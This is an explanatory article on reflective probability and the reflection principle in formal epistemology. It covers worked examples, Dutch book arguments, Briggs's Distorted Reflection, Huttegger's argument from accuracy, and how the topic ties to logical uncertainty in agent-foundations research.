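# Reflective probability: how a reasoner can assign credences to its own future reasoning, and when it should correct that reasoning

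## What it means to have a credence about one's own future reasoning

Reflective probability is a reasoner's credence about its own later credences or conclusions. For example, a mathematician might have a 60% credence that a week's work will convince her of a conjecture, and a 90% credence that the conjecture is true given that the work convinces her. Both are reflective probabilities. Philosophers study them in formal epistemology, the mathematical study of belief. Researchers in agent foundations, who look for a theory of reasoning agents with limited time and computing power, also study them because such an agent must decide how much to rely on its own later conclusions.

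### Credences and how they change

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). For example, a reasoner with credence 0.45 in a claim regards 45 cents as the fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. It would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026), a paper on the foundations of physics, explains probability this way, using a gambler who trades in tickets.

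A conditional probability, P(q | r), is the credence in q on the supposition that r is true. It equals the credence in "q and r" divided by the credence in r, so long as the latter is above zero. The reasoner need not think r at all likely. Conditional credences also fix unconditional ones:

P(q) = P(r) × P(q | r) + P(not r) × P(q | not r)

An expectation is an average of the values a quantity might take, weighted by their probabilities. The expectation of a fair die roll is 3.5, even though no roll can be 3.5. The quantity can also be a credence. Someone who thinks tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to give a 20% or an 80% chance of rain has an expectation of 50% for the forecast.

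Conditionalization is the usual rule for changing credences. When the reasoner learns E, its new credence in each claim q becomes its old credence in q given E, so that P_new(q) = P(q | E). *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) introduces it as the most famous norm proposed for changing credences. A reasoner that follows it has in effect decided beforehand how each possible piece of evidence would change its opinions. The rule is harder to apply to thinking, because a reasoner that has only thought has no obvious E to learn.

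Standard probability theory does not allow for learning by thought, because it assumes that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. This assumption is called logical omniscience. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) show how it follows from the laws of probability in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, then in ordinary logic every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability make a claim at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a reasoner that is certain of 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of φ, even if it has not computed any digits of pi. If φ is false, the same argument forces the reasoner's credence in φ to be 0, so no credence between 0 and 1 is allowed.

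People do not reason like this, and often it would be silly to try. In a 1967 passage quoted in *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019), the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage was inclined to think that any attempt to allow for this cost would end in paradox. Hacking started from that passage in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) and looked for a way to allow for the cost anyway.

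The standard theory omits logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things already known, such as the output of a known computation. Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, ask whether the googolth digit of pi is odd (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). A credence of 0.5 seems right, although logic alone settles the answer. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, argues that people in such cases have the information they need but have trouble accessing it. A weak chess player who walks into a mate in two knew where every piece could go but failed to combine that knowledge. Someone wondering whether a long number is prime is in much the same position, since the visible digits settle the matter.

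### The two parts of a reflective probability

Let q be some claim, and suppose a reasoner is going to think about it for a while. Its reflective probability has two parts:

- how likely it is that the reasoner will conclude q;
- how likely q is, given that the reasoner does conclude q.

The first is a forecast about the reasoner, and the second measures the reasoner's reliability on this question. Both also have a graded form. Let P₀ be the reasoner's present credences and P₁ its later ones. The first is then P₀(P₁(q) = x), the present credence that the later credence in q will be x. The second is P₀(q | P₁(q) = x), the present credence in q given that the later credence will be x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* states the reflection principle as the rule that this second credence should be x.

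That rule is demanding because it requires complete deference to one's future opinions. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) illustrates such deference with a trusted weather forecaster. Elga's probability for rain, given that the forecaster's is 60%, is also 60%. But he counts our future selves among the advisors whose opinions should guide us with less than full authority. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why one might not defer completely. A doctor has just settled on a diagnosis of embolism when a colleague points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. Had she considered her lack of sleep an hour earlier, before working through the test results, she might have been fairly sure that she would settle on embolism and still have doubted that conclusion's reliability. Such doubt also has some general support, since the encyclopedia reports that psychologists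 who compare people's confidence with their accuracy find that high confidence tends to be overconfidence, as in eyewitness testimony.

"Reflective probability" has no single fixed definition, and most of the relevant literature uses other names. Gaifman's *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities*, first published in 1986, deals with probabilities of probabilities in general. Its reasoner assigns probabilities to the probabilities held by someone with maximal knowledge, who need not be the reasoner's later self. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* comes closer to this topic under the heading "Probabilities of Future Probabilities". It considers a reasoner about to change its degree of belief in some claim after an unspecified learning experience, a "black box". A few minutes of hard thought can be treated as an experience of this kind.

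A third name is self-trust, the expectation that one's later credences will be at least as good a guide as one's present ones. Garrabrant and colleagues set a slightly stronger requirement, that a good reasoner working on a hard problem should expect its future beliefs about the problem to be more accurate than its current ones. They list this separately from self-knowledge, which means that a reasoner that knows something also knows that it knows it. The distinction is useful because "reflection" can refer to either. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, it refers to a formal system's beliefs about its own present probabilities. If the system gives a sentence a probability between a and b, it should be certain that it does so. A system could meet that condition without assigning any probabilities to what it will believe in the future.

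Research on artificial agents uses another label, "Vingean reflection", for the study of how to reason about agents more intelligent than oneself. A later self that has had longer to think is a mild case of such an agent. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) separate Vingean reflection from logical uncertainty, which they describe as reliable reasoning with bounded deductive capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) follows the same division and puts a topic called "Reflective Induction Confidence" under Vingean reflection.

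### An example: is this number prime?

Suppose a reasoner has a few minutes to judge whether a large number is prime. It doesn't have time for a full proof, so it will use a quick method to reach a verdict. It knows from its own habits that it will feel sure of either verdict. Its credence that the number is prime will be 0.99 if the verdict is "prime" and 0.01 if the verdict is "not prime". For now, it assigns credence 0.5 to reaching each verdict.

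It also has a view of how good its verdicts are. Given the verdict "prime", it thinks the number is prime with probability 0.8. Given the verdict "composite", it thinks the number is prime with probability 0.1. From these figures its present credence follows:

P₀(prime) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

Its expected later credence is a different sum:

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.50

The reasoner therefore expects to become more confident, on average, that the number is prime. The four possible outcomes help show where the extra 0.05 comes from.

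| | Number is prime | Number is composite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict "prime" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Verdict "composite" | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The verdict is wrong in two of the four cells, which have a combined probability of 0.15. Yet after either verdict, the reasoner will assign a probability of only 0.01 to being wrong, so it expects to be overconfident either way. After "prime", its credence that the number is prime will be too high by 0.19 (0.99 against 0.8), and after "composite", too low by 0.09 (0.01 against 0.1). Each error has probability one half, and because they are in opposite directions they partly cancel, leaving the gap of 0.05 (half of 0.19 minus half of 0.09).

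*Redesigning quantum theory* states the equality that this reasoner breaks. The gambler's probability for an event now should be a mixture of the probabilities the gambler might assign later, each weighted by the present probability of assigning it:

P₀(A) = Σ qᵢ × P₀(P_τ(A) = qᵢ)

Here τ is the later time and the qᵢ are the credences the gambler might then have. The paper treats the equality as a matter of coherence. This is disputed, and the example shows why someone might disagree. The reasoner's present credences do not contradict each other, because the table is an ordinary probability distribution. The 0.99 is a prediction the reasoner makes about itself, much like a prediction that it will be hungry by noon, and is not part of that distribution.

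The gap shows that the reasoner does not expect to conditionalize on its verdict. If it did, learning "my verdict was 'prime'" would take its credence to 0.8, learning "my verdict was 'composite'" would take it to 0.1, and the average of the two would be its present 0.45. Whatever the numbers, a reasoner that is sure it will learn only truths and will conditionalize on what it learns cannot expect its credence to rise or fall on average.

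The 0.8 is an average over every course the working might take that ends in "prime". Once the reasoner has seen its working, it may sometimes be justified in a credence of 0.99. But if half of these courses (by probability) justify 0.99, the other half can justify only 0.61, since the two must average 0.8. A reasoner that ends at 0.99 every time is therefore overconfident in the weaker half.

The equality is also a fairly weak test. If the number in the example is instead prime with probability 0.8 given "prime" and 0.2 given "composite", present credence and expected later credence are both 0.50, but the reasoner still expects to be badly overconfident whichever verdict it reaches. Detecting this requires looking at each verdict separately, as the second part of a reflective probability does. *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer paper behind the work of Garrabrant and colleagues on digits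 of pi, uses a test of this sort. In the long run, the kind of reasoner that the paper constructs gives a claim a probability of at least 0.95, conditional on later finding the claim more than 95% likely. The reasoner with the large number fails this test, because it gives "the number is prime" a probability of only 0.8, conditional on later finding it 99% likely.

### The coin, the number and the verdict

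People can easily confuse uncertainty about the number with uncertainty about the verdict, especially if they are used to thinking of reaching the verdict as simply finding out the number. A tossed coin hidden under a cup would give the reasoner a third thing to be unsure of.

The reasoner's uncertainty about the coin is empirical, meaning that it is about how the world is. A year of thought would not move the reasoner's credence from 0.5, but lifting the cup would settle the question at once. The reasoner could settle the question about the number by factoring it, which takes enough arithmetic but no new observation.

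A reasoner that answers "prime" to every number, and knows this about itself, can tell its verdict in advance. The verdict is no evidence about whether the number is prime, so the reasoner's credence that the number is prime, conditional on the verdict "prime", is its initial credence of 0.45. If reaching the verdict still raises its credence to 0.99, the gap between its present credence and its expected later credence grows to 0.54. Ulysses was in a similar position when he expected the Sirens' song to entrance him, because he could predict his later state fairly well but did not want to defer to it.

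A reasoner can also be certain about the number but uncertain about what it will conclude. Suppose a friend shows the original reasoner two factors of the number, so it is certain the number is composite. It can still be unsure what its quick method would conclude about the same number a year from now, once it has forgotten the factors. By the table, the method returns "prime" for composite numbers like this one with probability 0.10 / 0.55, or about 18%. The two uncertainties merge only if the reasoner is sure its method never errs, in which case it gives "the number is prime" and "I will conclude that it is prime" the same credence.

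Whether uncertainty about the verdict is empirical or logical depends on the reasoner. If a program can read its own code and input and will run without interruption, the verdict is the output of a known computation, so the uncertainty is logical. A person's verdict depends partly on empirical matters, such as sleep and whether the phone rings. The uncertainty can even be entirely about the coin, if heads means that the reasoner will judge the number 7 and tails that it will judge 8, and it knows the right answer for each. Unlike claims about the coin or the number, a claim about the verdict is about the reasoner itself.

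The two parts of a reflective probability, the prediction of a future conclusion and the trust placed in it, can differ greatly. The reasoner that always says "prime" knows exactly what it will conclude but considers the conclusion worthless. Demski's essay *Reflective Bayesianism* describes the opposite case. A reasoner that cannot factor a number in its head may have no idea what an accurate factoring algorithm would output, yet still prefer the credences it would get by running the algorithm to its current ones. Demski concludes that a reasoner can gain better information by thinking longer, without any new observation, which the logically omniscient reasoner of the standard theory could never do.

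### What will I conclude, and should I correct it?

A reasoner that is about to think something over can ask two questions. The first is "What will I conclude?", which it answers with a prediction. That prediction can be useful in itself. For example, the reasoner that always says "prime" can predict its answer and skip the few minutes of thinking.

The second question, "Should I correct it?", comes up when the reasoner expects to reach one credence in a claim but would now assign a different one on learning that it had reached it. In the example, the reasoner finishes its work, arrives at "prime" with a credence of 0.99, and remembers deciding beforehand that such a verdict deserved 0.8. Correcting the verdict means moving from 0.99 to 0.8. The reason to do so is that the reasoner chose 0.8 with its record of errors in view and before the verdict had made it feel sure. But it also chose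 0.8 before doing any of the work, and it may since have noticed that this run went unusually well. In that case 0.8 is too low for this run, though the feeling of having done well may be part of what makes the reasoner overconfident.

To correct a credence, a reasoner must also have a view about whether it is too high or too low. Demski points out that one can believe one's credences are miscalibrated, so that claims held at 80% do not come true 80% of the time, without believing that they are too high or that they are too low. The reasoner with the large number does have such a view, because it has a figure for each verdict.

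## The reflection principle: agreeing in advance with one's later self

Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle in a 1984 paper, *Belief and the Will*:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x

The reflection principle covers every claim A and every later credence x to which the reasoner gives positive probability, so a reasoner that obeys it treats its later self as an expert on everything.

Two weaker rules share the name. Multiplying both sides by P₀(P₁(A) = x) and summing over every x gives the expectation form. It requires present credence to equal expected later credence, a rule that the reasoner with the large number broke. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), van Fraassen gives an even weaker form, which requires only that present credence lie within the range of later credences that the reasoner thinks possible. In his example of a clearly faulty forecast, a weather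 forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news, although his own procedures guarantee that his morning update will be below 20% whatever data come in overnight.

The range form applies to the value of a bet as well as to a credence, which makes it strong enough to imply that P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x. Consider a ticket that is void unless the reasoner's later credence in A is exactly x. If it is x, the holder gains 1 − x if A is true and loses x if A is false. The reasoner will value the ticket at zero whatever its later credence is, because either the ticket is void or the expected gain and loss balance. Zero is therefore the only value in the range, so the ticket must also be worth zero today, and the equation follows by algebra. The argument assumes that the reasoner will know its own later credence, since otherwise it could not tell whether the ticket was void.

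### Deriving the principle from conditionalization

Suppose a doctor is waiting for a laboratory result that will be red, orange or green. Her credences in these are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Her credence that the patient has a certain disease is 0.8 given red, 0.8 given orange and 0.2 given green. If she conditionalizes, she will end at 0.8 after red or orange, so learning now that she will end at 0.8 tells her only that the result is one of those two. Her credence in the disease given that information is

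(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8) / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8

as the principle requires. The general proof does the same with any number of possible results. It collects those that lead to a later credence of x, and since A has probability x given each of them, A also has probability x given that one of them is true.

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets out what the proof takes for granted:

- The doctor is certain that she will conditionalize. This is what links "red or orange" to "I will end at 0.8".
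- She is certain that she will learn only truths. If she might misread green as red, ending at 0.8 no longer shows that the result was red or orange.
- She knows her own present credences, including the conditional ones. Without them she could not work out which results lead to 0.8.
- Exactly one of the possible results will be what she learns.

Briggs also assumes that the reasoner can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right way to update.

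Van Fraassen's own argument was quicker. He held that a reasoner that changes its credences only by conditionalization automatically satisfies the range form. Briggs reports that Jonathan Weisberg objected in 2007 that this confuses the opinions the reasoner might in fact arrive at with those it thinks it might arrive at. The principle concerns only the latter. A doctor who always conditionalizes, but wrongly suspects that somebody will drug her tonight, can violate reflection without ever breaking conditionalization. Conversely, a doctor may be certain today that she will conditionalize, and so satisfy reflection, but then panic when the result arrives and fail to conditionalize. Weisberg concluded that neither conditionalization nor reflection entails the other.

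The entailment does hold if the principle is about plans. Huttegger's *In Defense of Reflection* (2013) distinguishes the credence a reasoner plans to have from the credence it is certain it will have. If a reasoner plans to conditionalize on whichever of several results it gets, its planned credences average out to its present credence, whether or not it trusts itself to carry out the plan. Huttegger thinks van Fraassen had this version in mind. This version does not cover a reasoner's predictions of what it will actually believe.

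### A sure loss at the races

Van Fraassen first defended the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the reasoner's own credences but together guarantee a loss. In his example, the reasoner is thinking about a horse race. It has credence 0.4 that its later credence in the horse winning will be 1/3, and credence 0.3 that its later credence will be 1/3 and the horse will lose. That leaves 0.1 for a later credence of 1/3 and a win, so

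P₀(win | P₁(win) = 1/3) = 0.1 / 0.4 = 1/4

where the principle requires 1/3. A bookmaker can exploit the difference with three bets. The construction here is Briggs's, with a stake of $60 to keep the amounts whole.

1. Today the reasoner sells the bookmaker a ticket that pays $60 if the horse wins. The price is $15, a quarter of the prize. If the reasoner's later credence is not 1/3, it refunds the $15 and the ticket is void.
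2. Also today, they bet on the later credence. The bookmaker pays the reasoner $3 if it is 1/3, and the reasoner pays the bookmaker $2 if it is not. This is fair because 0.4 × $3 equals 0.6 × $2.
3. Later, if the reasoner's credence is 1/3, it buys a $60 ticket on the horse for $20, which is then a fair price.

| What happens | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Reasoner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later credence 1/3, horse wins | −$45 | +$3 | +$40 | −$2 |
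| Later credence 1/3, horse loses | +$15 | +$3 | −$20 | −$2 |
| Later credence not 1/3 | $0 | −$2 | no bet | −$2 |

The reasoner loses $2 in every case, or 1/30 of the stake. In general, the loss as a fraction of the stake is the probability of reaching the later credence times the gap between the two figures, here 0.4 × (1/3 − 1/4). The bookmaker needs to know the reasoner's credences but nothing about the horse.

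The third bet is the ticket from van Fraassen's derivation of the full principle. The reasoner values this ticket today at 0.1 × $40 − 0.3 × $20, or −$2, and knows that it will later value the ticket at zero. So it pays $2 to give the ticket away today and later takes it back for nothing. Van Fraassen compares such trades to those of a small boy who values one block at three marbles and knows that in a year he will value one marble at three blocks. The boy trades three marbles for a block today, trades nine blocks to get the marbles back in a year, and ends up eight blocks poorer.

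Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that a reasoner would foresee the trap and refuse the first bets. Van Fraassen considers a similar reply, that the boy would stop halfway through, and answers that this contradicts the story, in which the boy is sure he will find the second trade fair.

### The sirens, a drug and a forgotten dinner

Several well-known cases suggest that a reasonable person can violate the principle. Ulysses believes that steering for the rocks would be disastrous, but he expects to believe, while he hears the Sirens, that it leads to peace and happiness. Under the principle, he should be confident that the rocks are a good destination, on the supposition that he will later be confident of it. His precautions against the Sirens make sense only if he rejects this.

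In 1991, David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. Under the reflection principle, someone certain of taking it tonight would already have to be 99% confident that they can fly.

William Talbott's example from the same year involves no faulty reasoning. You are eating spaghetti for dinner, and you know that you will eventually forget this meal but remember that you have spaghetti one night in ten. Your later credence that you had spaghetti tonight will be 0.1. That will be reasonable once you have forgotten the meal, but it would be absurd to adopt that credence now, while you are eating the spaghetti.

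In a stranger case from Frank Arntzenius, your credence changes even though you forget nothing. Monks toss a coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the trip with memories of the mountains. You can see that you are now on the mountain path. Once you arrive, you will remember the mountains correctly, but you will know that you would have the same memories after a sea voyage, so your credence that you came by the mountains will drop to 1/2.

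Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* amends the principle to deal with lost information. If you defer completely to an advisor's judgment, you should believe what the advisor would believe if given any extra evidence you have. Even if you will later forget that you ate spaghetti tonight, your later self would be sure of it if told, so you should be sure of it now. The amendment does not help with LSQ, because the drugged person is not missing any evidence. Spohn (2023) likewise calls the later self an expert when it is better informed, but lists drugs, forgetting, tiredness, brainwashing and prejudice as reasons why it may not be one.

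In principle, a bookmaker could still make money from all of these people. Michael Rescorla describes in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* how some philosophers concluded that Dutch books spread over time must prove nothing. That conclusion would undermine a leading argument for conditionalization, which uses a Dutch book of almost exactly the same form. Christensen was willing to accept it. He held that a conflict between my beliefs today and my beliefs tomorrow is no worse than one between my beliefs and yours. Briggs replies that nobody could plan or draw inferences over time if their earlier and later selves had no more need to agree than strangers do.

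### Van Fraassen's reply: a credence as a commitment

By 1995 van Fraassen had stopped relying on the Dutch book, which he thought rested on too simple a model of decisions, but he still defended the principle without exceptions. His defence depends on a distinction between expressing an opinion and reporting a fact about oneself. In Moore's paradox, "It will rain, and I do not believe that it will rain" could well be true of someone, but nobody can coherently hold it as an opinion. Van Fraassen thinks that violations of reflection are incoherent in a similar way, because stating a credence means taking a stand, and a person cannot do this wholeheartedly while regarding their own way of changing their mind as unreliable in a known direction.

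Van Fraassen imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in materialism, the philosophical view, and that her own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. She is not a materialist now. He compares asking her whether she will become one to asking the keeper of a department's cookie fund whether he will start stealing from it. Both should answer with a commitment. The scientist should say that, now that she knows about the danger, she will take care to change her mind only for good reasons. People who predict rain from the pain of their chilblains already do something similar when their chilblains get worse, because they start to require more pain before they predict rain. The reasoner with the large number could also recalibrate, by treating its feeling of near-certainty as an inclination and settling on 0.8, and it would then satisfy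 the principle.

If the deficiency also took away her ability to correct for it, van Fraassen would say that she would be unable to have considered opinions, so nothing she said then would express one. Reflection would not apply to that period, just as it does not apply to a time when she expects to be dead. On his view, then, in every supposed counterexample either the person can control the later state and should commit to managing it well, or they cannot control it and it contains no opinions to defer to.

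The reply is convincing for the sleep-talker and for the forecaster who can rewrite his manual, but less so for the doctor who diagnosed an embolism after 36 hours without sleep. Her diagnosis is surely an opinion, since she weighed test results to reach it, yet she may be too tired to correct it. Van Fraassen acknowledges a continuum and mentions a diner who feels more able to drive home with each drink, but he gives no clear point at which a state stops counting as an opinion. Making a commitment also does not change the evidence about whether one will keep it. Someone who has tried for years to be less overconfident can roughly predict from those attempts how the next one will go.

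He responds to the forgotten meal example by saying that one should later have no definite opinion about that particular day, only about how often one ate the dish. A completely vague opinion is consistent with any earlier credence, so it doesn't violate the reflection principle. But a person who had to bet on a randomly chosen night would reasonably use a probability of one in ten, which does violate it.

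Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock examined the principle in 1994 and treated it as a norm that can be overridden. Briggs reports that they asked who would satisfy it and described a character called Rational Joe. Joe sometimes misjudges how strongly his evidence supports a claim, but he corrects the mistake as soon as he notices it, and he expects to overestimate the support as much as he underestimates it. His expected later credence is therefore the right one, so he satisfies the expectation form of the principle. He would satisfy the conditional form as well only if his errors balanced at each later credence separately, which is a lot to require of someone only mildly idealized. Briggs doubts that the rest of us should copy Joe, just as people who make mistakes should not adopt an angel's policy of never apologizing.

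### Qualified and Distorted Reflection

Briggs solves the problem by writing the conditions into the principle. Qualified Reflection requires P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x only if the reasoner is certain that it will conditionalize and that whatever it becomes sure of will be true. Given the other assumptions of the derivation above, the principle follows from the laws of probability, so it doesn't need a Dutch book argument.

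Luc Bovens offered the case of a scientist at a small-town university as a counterexample to the reflection principle. She thinks she has strong evidence for an exciting hypothesis, but she knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and that they are right to. Bovens thought she should stand by the hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrived. Briggs disagrees, arguing that if the scientist expects to respond properly to true and non-misleading evidence, the prospect of later doubting the hypothesis is already a reason to doubt it.

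Hardly anyone is certain of always conditionalizing, so Briggs adds a version for everyone else:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x − Dₓ

Dₓ is the amount by which the reasoner expects x to exceed the credence that its evidence will support. For the reasoner with the large number, D is 0.19 at a later credence of 0.99 and −0.09 at a later credence of 0.01. In the horse race it is 1/12. Briggs calculates D for Maher's case of a magician called Persi. You are 90% sure that Persi knows how a fair coin landed, and you know that he is eloquent enough to make you certain of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, the probability that he is right is 0.95, which is the 0.9 chance that he knows plus half of the 0.1 chance that he is guessing. So D is 0.05, and your present credence in heads, given that he will make you certain of it, should be 0.95. For LSQ, if nothing you could learn would support a belief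 that you can fly, subtracting D removes the drug's whole effect and leaves your credence where it was.

Anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability satisfies Distorted Reflection, because Dₓ equals x − P₀(A | P₁(A) = x). Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which also follows from those laws and is useful because it breaks a difficult quantity into easier parts. Here the parts are the ways one's thinking might go wrong and how likely each is, but the formula doesn't help one estimate them.

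A person who sensibly distrusts LSQ is still open to a sure loss. Briggs explains this by arguing that Dutch books can reveal either incoherence or self-doubt. A person who believes both a claim and its negation is incoherent, because no possible world makes both beliefs true. Self-doubt, as Briggs uses the term, is only the belief that one holds two such beliefs, which may well be true.

To distinguish incoherence from self-doubt, Briggs takes the bets the reasoner actually makes and asks how they would pay in every possible world, including worlds where its credences are different and it would not have made them. The reasoner is incoherent if those bets lose money in every world. Suppose the later credence in the horse turns out to be 1/2. The reasoner has then made only bets 1 and 2 and has lost $2. But in a world where its later credence is 1/3 and the horse loses, those two bets would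 have earned it $18, so they show self-doubt, not incoherence. The bets in the Dutch book against violating conditionalization lose in every world, assuming the reasoner cannot be mistaken about its evidence.

The contrast depends on which facts the test allows to vary. If the later credence stayed fixed, as the evidence does, the bets on the horse would also lose in every remaining world. Briggs lets it vary because a reasoner's credences determine which of these bets it accepts and, in part, which of them win. A reasoner that violates reflection suspects that it will later fail to conditionalize, and Briggs sees nothing wrong with that suspicion if it is well founded.

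### Huttegger's defence from accuracy

Huttegger argues that reflection is required of anyone who regards their own way of changing beliefs as rational, but he does not claim that it is required in all circumstances. His argument is based on accuracy and does not involve bets.

The case of the large number illustrates the argument. A common way to score a credence is by its squared distance from the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Given the verdict "prime", the reasoner thinks the number is prime with probability 0.8. A later credence of 0.99 then has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.99², or about 0.196. A later credence of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.16, which is the lowest possible. The reasoner therefore now expects to be more accurate if it plans to end at 0.8. Huttegger proves that, for a wide class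 of scoring rules, the later credences with the best expected accuracy are always those that satisfy reflection.

The proof does not require the reasoner to say what it is going to learn. Huttegger allows for experiences with no describable evidence, including thinking about a topic, which the next section discusses. But the reasoner must already be able to form opinions about its possible later credences, and it judges them all from its current point of view. The result is therefore about which later credences to plan for. A reasoner that predicts LSQ will keep it from following the plan can accept Huttegger's proof and still distrust the credences it will have while drugged.

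### Zollman and Dorst: not knowing one's own credences

Most of these arguments assume that reasoners know their own credences. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, ask what happens if they do not. Their main example is a fair coin. Today the agent has credence 0.5 in heads. If the coin lands heads, she will find out and become certain of it. If it lands tails, she will learn nothing and stay at 0.5. Her expected later credence is

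0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

so she violates the expectation form. There is no drug and no forgetting in this story, and her credences never get worse.

She cannot repair the mismatch by adjusting her present credence. If she raised it to 0.75 and would still keep it after tails, her expected later credence would rise to about 0.94. With this way of updating, the two match only if she is certain today that a fair coin will land heads. She could also satisfy the principle by staying at 0.5 even after news of heads, but she would then be discarding information. Zollman and Dorst point out that, whatever decision she faced, she would expect to do at least as well by keeping the information and violating reflection.

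The obvious remedy is for her to notice, after tails, that her credence is still 0.5 and infer that the coin landed tails. Zollman and Dorst describe two agents who fail to do this.

The unstable agent knows that her credence is 0.5. To remain unsure, she has to allow for a possibility that she ruled out yesterday, that the coin landed heads and she failed to become certain of it. The non-introspective agent never changes her view of how her credences respond to the coin. After tails her credence is 0.5, but she does not know this. She gives credence 0.5 to the possibility that the coin landed heads and she is already certain of it, so she knows nothing about herself that would let her infer tails.

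Whether a bookmaker can exploit these agents depends on the rules of betting. In the simplest setup, the agent posts her credences as prices each day, and the bookmaker chooses whether to buy or sell at those prices. Today he pays her $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. If her price tomorrow is $1, he makes no more bets, and his ticket pays out. If it is still $0.50, he sells her two such tickets, which are worthless because the coin must have landed tails. She loses $0.50 either way.

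In another version, the bookmaker names the prices and she accepts or refuses. He can still discover her credence with a test bet. He buys ten heads tickets from her today for $5 and offers to sell her one back tomorrow for $0.99. She accepts only if she is certain of heads, and he then collects on the other nine. If she refuses, he sells her twenty tickets for $10, a price she considers fair. She loses $4.99 after heads and $5 after tails.

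Both schemes work because the bookmaker can respond to what she does. In a third set-up he must decide today which bets to offer on both days, but he can still trap the unstable agent. Today's bet costs her $1 if the coin lands heads and she becomes certain of it, pays her $2 if it lands tails, and costs her $100 if it lands heads and she stays unsure, which she has ruled out. She accepts. Tomorrow's bet is void if she is certain of heads. Otherwise it pays her $7 on heads and costs her $3 on tails, which looks attractive to someone whose credence in heads is 0.5. She loses $1 overall in both cases she now thinks possible.

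The non-introspective agent is safe from a sure loss under these rules. She accepts a bet today only if its payoffs on heads and on tails add up to at least zero. Tomorrow, if she is certain of heads, she accepts only a bet that does not lose on heads, and if her credence in heads is 0.5, she applies the same test as today. In every combination, her winnings after heads and after tails add up to at least zero, so she cannot lose in both cases.

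| Betting set-up | Unstable agent | Non-introspective agent |
|---|---|---|
| She posts prices and the bookmaker responds | Sure loss | Sure loss, unless she learns from her own prices |
| He offers bets and can react to her answers | Sure loss | Sure loss, unless she learns from her own answers |
| He fixes both days' bets in advance | Sure loss | No sure loss |

The exceptions in the right-hand column matter most. The bookmaker's schemes assume that the non-introspective agent will reliably act on her credences, and that everyone knows it. But then she, like the bookmaker, can infer her credences from her behaviour. When she sees that she is about to post a price of $0.50, she can infer that her credence is 0.5 and that the coin landed tails. This saves her from the loss, but she now knows her own credence and no longer violates reflection. So if she reliably acts on her credences, her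 violation lasts only until her actions reveal them. If she fails to draw the inference, the bookmaker can exploit her. Zollman and Dorst conclude that people who think lasting violations can be rational must also suppose that the link between credence and action is unreliable.

They think such unreliability is plausible. On one model from cognitive science, a person with credence 0.4 in a claim acts on it by imagining a few cases, each with a 0.4 probability of making the claim true, and using the proportion in which it is true. If she imagines ten cases, the claim will be true in at least half of them about 37% of the time, and she will then accept an even-odds bet on it. She therefore cannot conclude from accepting the bet that her credence was 0.5 or more. So she can remain uncertain about her own credences even after observing her actions, and can continue to violate reflection.

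But this noise also makes it hard to say what a Dutch book is. Someone with credence 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails is incoherent by any standard, yet she would sometimes refuse one of the bets meant to exploit her, so no loss would be certain. Zollman and Dorst consider testing the underlying credences as if there were no noise. They would then have to decide how much the agent and the bookmaker may learn from her actions, and if those actions reveal her credences perfectly, her violation is short-lived again. They leave open which notion of coherence suits an agent who knows that her actions are a noisy guide to her beliefs.

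## When beliefs change through thinking alone

The doctor waiting for a red, orange or green laboratory result could say in advance what she would believe after each colour. As long as she was sure she would conditionalize, she satisfied the reflection principle. A mathematician about to think for an hour cannot do the same, because she isn't waiting for new evidence. Her credences may still change a great deal, and she needs some other reason to agree in advance with her later credences.

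### Why the derivation from conditionalization fails

A logically omniscient reasoner is already certain whether the large number in the earlier example is prime, so none of its credences change when it conditionalizes on the output of a calculation. It satisfies the reflection principle, but only because it has nothing left to calculate.

A limited reasoner can have a credence of 0.45 that the number is prime, but the derivation also requires it to know how likely the number is to be prime given each train of thought it might have in the next few minutes. The doctor knew how likely the disease was given each colour, but the reasoner could hardly work out its own probabilities without going through those trains of thought. Demski contrasts two surprises. Someone might decide in advance that, if a UFO landed in the yard, they would conclude they were hallucinating. But if they imagine seeing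 a convincing proof of something they had thought false, they may only be able to say that they would have to consider it carefully.

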